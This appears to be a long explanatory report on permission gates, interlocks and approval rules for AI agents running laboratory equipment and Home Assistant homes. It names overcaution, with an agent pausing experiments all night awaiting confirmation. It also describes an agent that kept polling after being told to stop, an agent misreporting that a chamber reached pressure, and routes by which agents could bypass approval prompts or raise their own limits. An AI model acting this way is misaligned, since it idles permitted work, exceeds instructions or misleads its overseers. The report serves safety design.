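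A Recipe key also lets its holder start any valid recipe any number of times. The Toronto laboratory in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* uses a narrower permission for its chemical analyzer. A researcher approves a whole campaign once, including the method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the samples the agent may use. The agent then works within those limits without further approval. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results.

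That system's interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving a campaign of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The change went straight into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. Someone will eventually need to change any limit tight enough to matter, so the gate should include a proper way to do that.

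The sputtering machine had comparable limits on film thickness, run time and how quickly power could be increased, but only as written policy. The operator applied them without any enforcement by the key or the interlocks.

### Interlocks on the operator's path

The control software checks its interlocks where it sends commands to the hardware. Operator panel commands and agent tool calls both pass through this point, so an interlock that blocks a panel button also blocks the equivalent tool call, and the laboratory has only one set of rules to maintain. The agent can read those rules with one of its Read tools but cannot bypass them.

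An operator and an agent who follow the same rules could still send conflicting commands, so shared rules do not replace a shared lock like the one proposed for the Advanced Photon Source. The control software reduces the risk of conflict by refusing direct device commands while a recipe is running. But if an agent with a Manual key notices a wrong gas flow halfway through a run, it cannot correct the flow by direct command and may have to abort the recipe.

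Interlocks designed for a human operator can also rely on what the operator would normally notice, such as whether the holder is empty. The machine has no sensor for this, so an agent cannot check it.

Nobody has deliberately tried to defeat these protections. Penkov's team describes them from the documentation and source code and does not claim they would withstand a determined attack. For comparison, the team cites Wang and colleagues, who ran 1,932 attack scripts against the trapped-ion filter and found ways around its code screen. The sputtering experiments show how the protections worked with an agent trying to make mirrors, which is a much easier test than an attack.

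### A validator that can decline to judge

Before the software saves a recipe, a validator checks it against a set of signatures, which presumably define the available commands and their arguments. If no signatures are loaded, the validator reports that it cannot validate the recipe. A less carefully designed validator would pass the recipe because it would find no errors with nothing to check against.

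The validator could still reject valid recipes and pass faulty ones. It treated a semicolon, slash or hyphen inside a comment as the start of a command, so a harmless note could cause a recipe to be rejected. It also did not check the names of power-supply settings. In the first chamber run, a recipe passed validation but then paused because the supply's driver rejected a setting name, and the agent aborted the run.

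A mistake in the machine's own documentation could mislead the agent too. The agent could request a description of the recipe language from the machine, which should have kept the description up to date. But the description listed "open" and "close" as arguments for the shutter, while the software that reads recipes required a position.

### Four scored mirrors

Penkov's team kept the agent away from the measurements that determined its score. A separate supervising model session read the laboratory's archive and gave the agent the deposition rates. The agent's notebook account could read and write only one new project. A person entered the X-ray measurements, so the agent could not make a bad mirror pass by editing the results.

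Before the experiments, the team tested this boundary by searching for the earlier recipes from the agent's account. The searches found nothing, and direct requests for the recipes got the same refusal as requests for nonexistent records. The agent had no file, terminal or web tools that it might have used to reach them another way.

A mirror passed if its average period was within 3% of the reference. Three earlier runs with identical timing had differed by 1.7%, so the threshold was strict but realistic. The team had planned to compare the agent's mirrors with one made from a human-written recipe in the same software, but it never made that mirror and scored the agent against the 6.85-nanometer target instead. Without that control, the experiment can't separate the agent's errors from effects of the new software.

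| Chamber run | Average period | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | Fail |
| 3 | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | Fail |
| 4 | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | Pass |
| 5 | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | Pass |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 controlled the first chamber run, which deposited nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 controlled the others. Runs 2 and 3 used the same layer times, and their periods differed by 0.8%, so the large error was systematic. The carbon source was depositing about 30% faster than its recorded rate.

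The agent used the measurements to build a new model. It assumed that nothing settles during the first 6.07 seconds of each deposit and that carbon then builds up at 0.05516 nanometers per second. The new carbon time was

0.785 × 6.85 / 0.05516 + 6.07 ≈ 103.6 seconds,

about 30 seconds shorter than before. Run 4 passed with this correction. For run 5 the agent mainly lengthened the ruthenium time, from 37.3 to 43.3 seconds, which brought the error below 1%.

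The agent used a measured failure to correct its next attempt, and the software checks had revealed little about the quality of the first two mirrors. These results come from four mirrors of one design, made in one chamber, so they are limited evidence about sputtering in general.

### Errors that passed every check

**An empty holder.** In the first attempt at run 2, the operator forgot to load the piece of glass that the agent was supposed to coat. The machine completed every step without an alarm. The layers alone take

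30 × (31.3 + 133.4) + 418 ≈ 5,360 seconds,

or about 89 minutes, where the 418 seconds are for a base layer under the stack. A thickness check later that day exposed the mistake. A sensor in the holder could have prevented it, and so could a step in which a person confirms that the glass is in place.

The recipe for runs 2 and 3 passed the validator but produced the wrong mirrors. A more advanced gate could have calculated the layer thicknesses from the laboratory's recorded rates, but it would also have gotten 6.85 nanometers, because the agent had used the same rates. X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the error.

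The agent used the wrong deposition rate for the ruthenium adhesion layer, which was meant to help the stack stick to the glass. The layer was supposed to be 19.7 nanometers thick, but the agent calculated the deposition time from a recorded rate that came from ruthenium layers only about 1.5 nanometers thick. In all four mirrors, the adhesion layer measured about 13 nanometers.

The agent had evidence of this problem before the experiments ended. One revised analysis and later three put the layer at about 13.1 nanometers, but the agent judged the figure unreliable and kept the old deposition time. In the last run, it deposited a single ruthenium film for 424 seconds. The film was 12.8 nanometers thick, so the source was delivering 36% less than the recorded rate. The team ended the experiments before the agent could test a corrected time.

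While preparing instructions for the chamber runs, Penkov's team found that the machine's configuration had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. Earlier recipes had worked in the emulator because it used the same configuration, but they would have opened the wrong valves on the real machine. The team corrected the labels before the agent used the chamber. If one of the gases had been flammable, an interlock that relied on the label could have guarded the wrong valve.

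None of these mistakes damaged the machine. An operator could add a sensor for the glass or test each gas line, but no limit on commands would have revealed that the carbon source had sped up.

### When "accepted" does not mean "done"

Every tool that changes the sputtering machine returns as soon as the control software accepts the request. The interlock check comes later, and a denial appears only in the event log. An agent can therefore receive a success message for an action that an interlock is about to block.

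Penkov's team recommends verifying after each command, which means making a second call to read the state of the device or recipe. For a power supply, a careful version would look like this:

1. The agent sends the command to switch on and receives "accepted".
2. It checks the event log for an interlock denial or an alarm.
3. It reads the supply's measured output and confirms that the reading is newer than the command.
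4. It continues only if the output has the expected value.

The age of the reading matters. In the first chamber run, the supplies were delivering 0 volts, but the agent's readings did not update, so it could not tell that the discharge had failed to start. A researcher at the machine noticed and ordered an abort. The team then required recipes to confirm that both discharges were burning before any material could reach the glass.

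A single fresh reading can also be misleading. The recipe command that waits for a target pressure ends at the first reading past that target, and in run 2 a brief surge of gas ended the wait. The agent wrongly reported that the chamber had reached the required pressure. Requiring several acceptable readings in a row would filter out most surges.

A harness can check the effects of actions automatically instead of relying on the agent to do so. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, the operator links each action to the measurements that should show its effect, and the harness returns those measurements after every change. The choice of measurement matters because a count of commanded steps would have looked like success when the microscope's positioning motor jammed. The agent commanded 6,000 steps, but later analysis of the images showed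 that the microscope had moved only about 6.5 nanometers. *AutoLab* (2026), on a remotely operated test platform for wireless networks, likewise calls for software to track measured outcomes "rather than equating command delivery with success".

The reply can also be more precise. Parzella (2021), in *Source code for secsgem.secs.data_items.hcack*, lists reply codes for chip-factory equipment that distinguish "Acknowledge" from "Acknowledge, will finish later" and "Denied, cannot perform now". An optional extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets a server answer a slow request with an identification number, which the agent can use to check whether the work is still running, has finished or has failed. But "completed" would mean only that the operation had ended, as the coating run on the empty holder did.

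If the connection drops just after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the command ran. After reconnecting, the sputtering machine's MCP server automatically repeats only read requests, because repeating a command that toggles a valve would undo the first one. The agent has to check the valve's state before deciding what to do.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that repeating a longer operation can change the sample. Restarting an interrupted coating recipe would put a new stack on top of an unfinished one. The identification numbers in Model Context Protocol's extension help avoid this because they remain valid after a disconnection, but only if the agent received the number before the connection dropped.

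The abort tool also returns immediately, but the shutdown it starts took about 30 seconds, so anyone who touched the machine as soon as the tool replied would be too early. If the recipe had opened a dialog box on the operator's screen, the shutdown could stall until somebody closed it, which might take hours at night.

A pause offers even less protection, because it stops only the recipe. When a fault paused a recipe, the machine did not close any valves or shut off any gas, because its configuration did not define a state to hold during a pause. The laboratory has to define that safe state in advance.

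The tool for direct device commands expects a bare value for a valve but a command name for a power supply. The control software accepted one malformed command, then discarded it without logging anything. The sender believed that a supply was on when it was still off. The sender needed to read the supply's actual output to discover the error, because the log had no record of it. A discarded "off" command would be more dangerous, because somebody might touch equipment that was still live.

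*APEXA* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that process synchrotron data. Their requests pass through an institutional gateway that handles only text and can silently drop a tool call. A result could then pass a test based only on the agent's account of its work, even though the calculation never ran.

Some status information is ambiguous even when it is accurate. The sputtering machine's list of active alarms keeps each alarm until an operator resets it, so a listed alarm may refer to a problem that is already over. A missing key, a missing software license and a disabled agent server all look like an unreachable server, so the agent can't tell whether somebody has withdrawn its access or a cable has come loose.

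### Refused in local mode

Industrial machines often have a setting that determines whether the person at the machine or a remote computer is in control. Chip factories use a standard called GEM for this, which the industry association SEMI first published in 1993. Cimetrix, a supplier of software for factory equipment, explains that in local mode a remote computer can still read data but cannot start a job or make anything move. The operator chooses between local and remote mode with a two-position switch, which the remote computer cannot change.

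Local mode protects somebody working on the machine from an unexpected start. Under GEM it also prevents the remote computer from stopping or pausing a running job, so the person at the machine has to be ready to stop or pause it.

The sputtering machine's software has local and remote modes too. It refused three uploads because it was in local mode. The agent's instructions were to stop at that point, but it kept checking whether the machine had returned to remote mode. The supervising session ended the agent's session before the agent had uploaded anything.

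The gate worked, since no recipe reached the machine. The repeated checks broke none of the gate's rules because they were reads, which every tier allows. But if an operator had switched to remote mode for a different job, the agent could have uploaded and started its recipe before the operator realized it was still waiting.

The study does not explain why the agent kept checking. The agent had been instructed to check the status of a running recipe every two minutes or more, and it may have done the same after the refusal. The team's list of 16 defects leaves out this episode, since it covers faults in the equipment, software and setup but excludes the agent's decisions. The team's statement that "no defect belongs to the agent" is therefore easy to misread, because the study separately describes five things the agent got wrong, including the polling.

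A laboratory could enforce the instruction to stop by having the harness end the session after a local-mode refusal. The control software could also keep the agent's write access off until a person turns it back on, even if the machine has returned to remote mode. For ordinary waiting, the Toronto laboratory uses a fixed background program that starts the agent only when a new measurement arrives, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking.

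## The Model Hardware Standard: faults blocked, and nights lost to caution

Each of the gates described so far protects one machine or one family of instruments. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common specification for the software between an agent and any device with a programmable interface. Laboratories and companies that tried MHS early have described their pilots, including a test with deliberately created faults and several nights of work lost because an agent stopped to ask permission.

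### How a description becomes a limit

MHS centers on a standard driver that accepts a few simple commands, mainly "read" and "write". An agent can use the same commands for a microscope, a robot arm or a liquid handler (a machine that pipettes small volumes).

The driver also stores facts that laboratories usually keep in paper manuals or staff memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. A user writes these facts as tags in ordinary language, or answers questions from an agent that writes the tags. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. With this file, an agent can use a device that is new to it.

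Standards for connecting laboratory instruments, such as SiLA 2 from 2018, already existed. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the preview by the IT company noze, what is new is that the device description is written for a language model and includes the physical constraints.

The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a limit on a robot arm's speed and angles. A limit might also cap the strength of a microscope's laser. Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at Janelia Research Campus, where the project began, relies on a laser limit. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical essay on the pilots, she says it keeps an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much light.

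Anthropic has not explained how the driver turns sentences into limits. Suppose a user writes, "Keep the arm below 20 centimeters per second when somebody is at the bench." The driver can enforce the speed, but it needs a sensor to detect the person. Without one, it must either always apply the cap or leave the sentence as advice to the model. The driver cannot enforce a limit that the user forgot to mention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, notes that hardware limits and allowlists in this kind of driver layer depend on the implementation.

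An agent can reach the driver through MCP, the command line or code files. With a code file, it can chain commands to several devices and run them faster than it could reason about each step. In the devpsu power-supply server, an agent with terminal access could avoid the approval prompt by using a different route. MHS can prevent an agent from bypassing its limits this way if all three routes pass through the driver. QuEra, a quantum-computing company that took part in the preview, reports in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

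Human approval is harder to preserve across the three routes. If the harness requires a person to approve each tool call, a single approval can start a script that makes a thousand writes.

### What Anthropic has not published

By early December 2026, Anthropic had apparently not released the specification. Its announcement still described the open-source release in November as a future step, to follow further safety evaluations with its partners. Two days after the launch, noze found no public text, license, written security model or conformance suite (tests that would show whether a driver follows the standard).

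| Matter | Known from the announcement and pilots | Not disclosed at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Devices declare them, and MHS enforces them outside the model | Who can change a limit, and what happens to a setting that has none |
| Access | Agents can use MCP, the command line or code | How a driver authenticates an agent, and whether users can have different roles |
| Interlocks | Devices can declare them | Whether one can cover two devices, or keep two permissions from being on together |
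| Refusals | One pilot blocked six faults | What the agent receives when the driver refuses a command |
| Records | Agents receive operating data from devices | Whether the driver logs commands, refusals and changes to limits |

QuEra (2026) says in its press release that agents inherit a device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops "by default". That wording leaves unclear whether a person or an agent can override these protections, and whether writes are off until a person enables them. MHS may deny by default, but nobody outside the preview can check this yet.

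The lack of rules on roles matters because an agent can help write the tags. If it can also edit them later, it may be able to raise its own limits, just as an agent with write access to Gigaclank's profile file could. Making the generated reference file read-only for the agent could prevent this.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to connect a liquid handler, a plate reader (which measures the liquid in each small well of a plastic tray), a robot arm and several cameras. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the plate reader had no programmable interface, only windows and buttons on a screen. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours.

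According to noze, the team then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

The faults were well chosen, because a check on the numbers in a command would miss every one of them. The command to pick up a plate, for example, is the same whether or not the plate is there. But the published summaries do not identify what blocked the faults. A driver can detect an active emergency stop with a simple fixed check. Detecting a rotated plate probably required a camera image, and if the model interpreted that image, the result depended partly on the model's judgment.

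Six cases also establish very little about reliability. Suppose the system blocks each fault with probability *b*, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks six in a row is *b*⁶. A system that misses one fault in four would still pass this test fairly often:

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18, or 18% of the time.

Setting *b*⁶ equal to 0.05 gives *b* ≈ 0.61, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of such faults. The system would have to block about 300 faults without a miss to bring that figure below 1%.

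Testing different faults would be more informative than repeating the same six 50 times, because a fixed rule would treat the repeats alike. All six were present before the equipment moved, but a plate can also slip while the arm is carrying it, or a colleague can open the reader's door after the check has passed. The researchers tested the system on faults and did not report how many legitimate commands it refused, whereas the trapped-ion gate was tested on 631 harmless scripts.

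After the fault test, the agent ran a dose-response experiment, which measures an effect at a series of concentrations. A colored dye stood in for a drug. The first curve was poor because the readings had saturated at high concentrations. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per milliliter, and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. The second curve was good, and nobody intervened.

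The team had designed the workflow to allow this. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates three permissions that the agent used: to judge whether a result was good enough, to consume another plate and to change the experiment. A gate that protects equipment controls none of them. The wells held dye, so the worst outcome was a wasted plate. If they had held the last of a patient's blood sample, the laboratory might have wanted the agent to judge the curve and then stop.

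### A bubbling well at Genentech

At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude coordinated a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure protein concentration. It also searched for good pipetting speeds and arrived at about 140 microliters per second for water and 10 for a protein solution. The company's experts considered both reasonable.

Protein solutions foam easily. Bubbles change the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and spoil the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude treated it as a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid further and produced more bubbles. The researchers had to tell Claude that the cause was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run.

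Nothing in the accounts suggests that any of these retries broke a limit. Drawing up liquid at a permitted speed was allowed each time, and the harm came from repeating it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the general problem that a series of calls can add up to an unacceptable outcome even if each call is allowed.

A gate can catch this particular series by counting failed attempts. After one failure in a well, it could refuse further mixing there and return "Well C4: possible bubbles. Use a clean well." However, whoever writes that rule has to know about foaming. The rule would also misfire if the liquid handler used one error code for both bubbles and an empty well. Each clean well also uses up more of the sample.

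Genentech saved the lesson in reusable "skills", procedures the agent can use in later runs. A skill makes the mistake less likely, but it does not block the retry as a retry count in the gate would. In the door-lock tests by Zhan and colleagues, giving models a written rule had no protective effect.

Sometimes no connected device can perform the right repair. The company Tetsuwan Scientific also had trouble with bubbles in its MHS pilot. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that in Anthropic's version, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's own report adds that the system had to ask a person to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back. Unattended work can therefore stop because nobody is there to do a physical task, even when the agent has every permission.

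### Paused nights at QuEra

QuEra builds quantum computers from individual atoms, which it controls with lasers. Each laser has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion, and a feedback system "locks" it there. When vibration or a change in temperature breaks the lock, the computer stops. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock. In the past, that sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

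Four specialists had written a recovery script by hand. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to figures noze compiled from the pilot. QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a test setup with about $700,000 of equipment. Separate instances of the model proposed a change, wrote it into a script, ran the script on the real laser and studied the log. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times, including overnight.

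The finished script restored the lock in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), usually within seconds. There were 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. After a disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still appear locked, so the script checks a separate wavelength measurement before it reports success. In the five failed trials, it correctly reported no success. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test setup.

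The 58% and 99.3% figures may come from different sets of disturbances, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic says the old script took several months to write, but QuEra says two to three weeks. Even so, the new script succeeded 695 times in 700, so it is clearly reliable against the faults in the test.

These trials tested the finished script, with no agent involved. During development, the agent often waited for human confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. The QuEra team accepted this because, as quoted by noze, "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

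The pauses seem to have come from the model's judgment rather than from a gate, so loosening the driver's limits would not have shortened them. The operators might have saved some of those nights by telling the agent in advance which actions they approved. QuEra also cannot rely on the pauses as protection, because a different model might judge the same action safe and go ahead.

Instructions can change how often an agent stops. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports simulated tests in which 12 models were explicitly told to quit when they lacked confidence. Their average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, the helpfulness score does not include the cost of an idle laser, and the models tested are more than a year old.

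### What a paused night is worth

A rough calculation shows when waiting is the better choice. The figures are illustrative, except for the $700,000, which is the approximate value of QuEra's test equipment.

Suppose a paused night costs $2,000 in lost work. The agent wants to take one action, which has a probability *p* of causing damage that costs *D*. Assume for now that a person checking the action in the morning would stop it if it was harmful. Going ahead is then cheaper on average if

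*p* × *D* < $2,000.

| Possible damage | Cost *D* | Expected cost if *p* = 1% | Cheaper choice | Wait if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laser loses its lock, and a script restores it | $10 | $0.10 | Go ahead | Never |
| An optical part burns out | $50,000 | $500 | Go ahead | 4% |
| The whole setup is ruined | $700,000 | $7,000 | Wait | 0.29% |

The probability is 1% in every row, but whether the agent should go ahead depends on how hard the damage is to undo. If a script can reverse the damage in seconds, the agent should go ahead even when it expects to fail. Stopping all night before such an action wastes nearly $2,000. QuEra's preference makes sense for actions like the one in the last row, but the accounts don't show which kind of action caused its pauses.

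An agent working through the night usually takes more than one risky action. If it takes 20, each with a 1% chance of burning out the optical part, the chance that the part burns out is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The expected damage is then about $9,100, and waiting becomes cheaper. An agent that weighed each action separately would go ahead all 20 times. The gate could prevent this with a limit for the whole night, such as three actions of this kind before a person has to approve more.

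Waiting is worth less if the reviewer doesn't catch every harmful action. If the reviewer stops only half of them, the benefit in the last row falls from $7,000 to $3,500, which still exceeds $2,000. Reviewers could catch even fewer if the agent asks so often that they approve by reflex. A pause can also cause harm, for example when a protein sample spoils on the bench while the agent waits.

*p* is the hardest number to find. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the trapped-ion scripts, showing that it is below the 0.29% in the last row would take about 1,050 independent trials without damage. A laboratory can run that many only if a failure has minor consequences. QuEra's agent tried about 12,500 combinations of the 12 settings of the laser's feedback system, and the system detected and reversed every one that broke the lock. None of them made the laser jump to another mode.

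Nobody can test an irreversible action this way, because the damage might happen on the first trial. The laboratory has to rely on physical reasoning, or on a hardware limit that makes the damage impossible. Possible injury to a person should not be part of this calculation. It calls for protective hardware, even if that means losing nights of work.

An action can also be irreversible for the experiment even if it leaves the equipment intact. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that checks the quality of measurements on a material. The measurement consumes the specimen, so a failure noticed only afterward "cannot be repaired by repeating it". If the specimen is unique, *D* may be the value of the whole study.

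Instead of going ahead or waiting until morning, an agent can call somebody. If waking that person costs $50 in lost sleep and overtime, the call is cheaper than either alternative in the last two rows of the table. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that laboratories already work this way to some extent. In an MHS pilot at the University of Washington, an agent watched a reaction that copies DNA and asked the researcher whether to stop it. When told to stop, it cooled the instrument to 4 °C and held it there. An agent can also set the risky action aside and do other permitted work until somebody answers.

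### Replacing the agent with a fixed script

QuEra's final product is an ordinary program that people can read. noze finds the same pattern in the other pilots, where the agent explores and then turns what it has learned into a script or procedure that handles the routine work. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it could write a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

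This arrangement concentrates the risk in a period people can prepare for. During exploration, QuEra used a separate test setup with limits set by people. Its engineers chose the agent's tasks and decided what counted as proof. According to QuEra, the laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from pursuing results that looked right but were wrong. The company also writes that people reviewed every step. Some of the work ran unattended overnight, though, so part of that review must have come afterward, when people could still reject a bad script but could not undo a bad command.

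Once the script is running, it will not misread a message or invent a new action at 3 a.m. It also never waits for reassurance. But it still changes the laser, so it needs permissions of its own. QuEra has not published a list of them, but the job suggests a division like this:

| Permission | Agent on the test setup | Recovery script in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lock signal and the wavelength | Yes | Yes |
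| Move the laser's frequency controls | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits, and only after the lock is lost |
| Change the settings of the feedback system | Yes, within limits | Only to restore approved values |
| Change limits or sensor calibrations | No | No |
| Edit the script | Yes, until people approve it | No |
| Start without a person present | Only for reversible actions | Yes, for a fixed number of attempts |

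The condition in the second row prevents the script from disturbing a working laser. It isn't sufficient, because a technician who adjusts the laser by hand will also knock it out of lock, and the script would treat this as a disturbance and start moving the same controls. The script therefore needs a maintenance switch that the technician can turn before starting work. It should also have to hold the same shared software lock as any other program that moves the laser.

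The limit on attempts covers failures that the script cannot fix. If a cable has come loose, a script without that limit could drive the controls back and forth until morning. With a limit of three attempts, for example, the script should then leave the laser in a safe state and call somebody.

The script also needs its own login, because if it uses the agent's, an operator who revokes the agent's access will disable the recovery too. Approval should apply to one exact version of the file, as with the fingerprints in the trapped-ion system, so that any later edit requires a new review. The driver's limits should stay in place, because a reviewer can miss a bug.

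Claude's script is difficult to review because it reads the instruments and chooses among many branches, while the hand-written version followed a fixed sequence of steps. One simulated run, as in the trapped-ion gate, cannot check every branch. QuEra relied on physical trials instead. Besides the 700 induced disturbances, the laser jumped to a wrong mode on its own 43 times during the pilot, and it recovered automatically every time. These results are good evidence that the script works for one laser on a test setup, but QuEra planned to move it next to its live machines, where other kinds of faults may occur.

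A fixed script can handle only the situations its branches cover. *PACE-SIMS* considers whether its agent is needed at all, given that a conventional program runs the instrument and enforces the limits. The paper argues for keeping the agent because it can respond to unforeseen problems while the specimen still exists. QuEra also still uses an agent to tune the feedback system, though it plans to package that work as a standalone tool.

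The laboratory-automation company Automata (2026) combines the two. Its scheduler runs a fixed plan and calls Claude only when something goes wrong. In its example, a robot arm reaches for a rack of tubes that is not there. Claude confirms this with the cameras, and the system finds the rack in a centrifuge. The scheduler then carries out the recovery steps and resumes the run without an operator.

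This saves a night that most schedulers would lose, but it also brings the agent back when the equipment is in a state nobody planned for and *p* is hardest to estimate. A cautious laboratory could then let the agent read everything but limit its writes to a short list of reversible recovery steps, such as returning a rack to its place. Anything else would wait for a person.

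## Home automation: a system that allows more by default

In most homes, a wrong command does little harm. If an agent turns on the wrong lamp, somebody notices at once and turns it off. Home Assistant, home-automation software owned by a nonprofit foundation, can control lights, heating, locks and hundreds of other kinds of device. It gives a newly connected agent much wider access than most of the laboratory gates do.

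### What a new connection can do

Home Assistant represents each thing it can read or control, such as a lamp or a thermometer, as an "entity". To connect an agent, the owner enables the MCP integration, pastes a web address into an app such as Claude or ChatGPT, and logs in. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the current documentation, describes two built-in sets of tools:

- **Device control** reads and operates only the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants.
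- **Home Assistant** reads every entity, the logs and the history, and can "perform any action". Only administrators can use it.

Home Assistant's *List of available actions* defines actions broadly enough to include turning on a light, setting a thermostat and restarting the system. The list of exposed entities applies to Device control but not to the second set of tools. If an owner leaves the front-door lock off that list, an agent with the second set can still unlock the door through a general tool named "Call action".

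Three settings determine what the main web address offers:

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | On | The agent gets both built-in sets, and any set that an integration adds later |
| Read-only | Off | The agent can change things as well as read them |
| Require an administrator account | On | Other household accounts cannot connect an agent here |

A new owner chooses to connect an agent but does not separately choose any of this access. The administrator requirement does restrict who can connect one, but the person who installs the software is usually an administrator and meets the requirement by logging in.

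The release of December 2, 2026 widened this access. According to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), an AI assistant can now add integrations, the components that connect Home Assistant to a brand or service. Some integrations include their own tool sets, and the default setting makes new sets available automatically. An agent could therefore gain tools by adding an integration, without the owner changing any setting.

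Earlier versions of the MCP server reached only the entities exposed to the voice assistant, according to a guide by SmartHomeScene. Owners who set up the integration before the new option existed keep their old selection, so an agent can have very different permissions in two homes with the same software version.

An owner can restore the narrower arrangement by turning off "Expose all AI tools" and selecting only Device control. The read-only setting removes every tool that isn't marked as harmless, so it depends on those marks being correct. It also still lets an administrator's agent read the whole history, which can show when the house is usually empty.

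Each tool set also has its own web address, where these settings don't apply and access is never read-only. If an owner makes the main address read-only but pastes the Device control address into a second app, that app can operate every exposed device.

### Which devices are exposed

Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the exposure list for Assist, the built-in voice assistant, exists to prevent accidental voice control of locks and garage doors. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes every entity as "opt-in", with nothing exposed until the owner chooses it.

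Some users report otherwise. Linwood reports in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant* that Assist had exposed one of two door locks, when Linwood had expected it to expose neither. In the forum post *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user with more than 6,000 entities complains that each new device is exposed automatically. The documentation and the posts may describe different versions or types of device. An owner should check the list of exposed entities before connecting an agent, and again after adding a lock.

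An agent can also use scripts to control devices that are not on the list. Home Assistant turns an exposed script into a tool that a language model can call directly. If a script named "Welcome home" turns on the hall light and unlocks the front door, exposing it lets the agent unlock the door even though the lock itself is not exposed.

### The case for allowing by default

If a household gives its agent 40 commands a day and has to confirm each one, it must make 280 confirmations a week, nearly all for lamps, music and blinds. Using a light switch is easier than finding a phone to approve the command, so the agent is no longer useful. The one request that deserves attention, such as opening the garage at midnight, is hard to notice among the other 279.

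The family may also turn the confirmations off. Claude asks before it uses a Home Assistant tool, unless the user chooses to always allow that tool. "Call action" is a single tool that covers many kinds of action, so someone who chooses to always allow it while adjusting a lamp also turns off confirmation for the lock. A gate that requires confirmation too often can therefore give less protection than one that requires it only for the lock.

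Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing what is permitted depends on somebody maintaining the list. Linwood, who has more than 1,100 active entities and adds more all the time, dislikes having to set each one and remember to do it. Even *Assist*, a forum request for a way to stop automatic exposure, accepts that this behavior suits many people and should remain the default.

The owner has also deliberately chosen to connect the agent. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) presents the owner's control over how and when to use AI as the project's main achievement. On this view, subjecting an administrator's decisions about their own lamps to software checks is overreach.

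This is a convincing case for letting an agent switch lights freely, but a much weaker one for letting it perform any action. A household could avoid nearly all of those 280 confirmations by exposing its lights, blinds and speakers through Device control alone. The wider set is useful for other work, such as finding out why an automation failed, but an owner could enable it for an evening and then turn it off. The administrator's consent also doesn't mean that everyone else in the house has agreed.

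### Locks, heaters, garage doors and alarms

The assumption that household mistakes are minor and easy to undo does not hold for a few devices. An agent can relock a door in a second, but somebody may have walked in while it was unlocked. Disarming an alarm is worse in one respect, because nothing visible happens and the family may not find out until after a burglary. A garage door exposes the house when it opens and can hit a person or a car when it closes.

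Designers can often restrict opening a door or disarming an alarm more tightly than the reverse. *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, a forum thread about Alexa, quotes Home Assistant's rules for Google's voice assistant. That assistant cannot open locks, garage doors or other doors, or disarm alarms, unless the owner has set a PIN and the user speaks it. Closing and locking need no PIN. Home Assistant has therefore denied these riskier actions by default, though a PIN would add little protection if it were stored in the agent's conversation.

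Neither turning a heater on nor turning it off is always safe. A heater turned on in an empty room can start a fire, and turning it off in a hard frost can burst the pipes. *Physical AI Safety*, a proposal on another forum, suggests that manufacturers attach machine-readable labels to their devices, such as "No-unattended" and "Max-6h-cont". A gate could use the first label to stop a heater from being turned on when nobody is home, if it can reliably detect whether anyone is there.

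A device's type does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Home Assistant puts blinds, gates and garage doors in one category, "covers", so a rule for all covers is either too strict for the blinds or too loose for the garage. A plug registered as a light because it once powered a lamp may later power a heater, and a rule that allows control of all lights would then allow control of the heater too.

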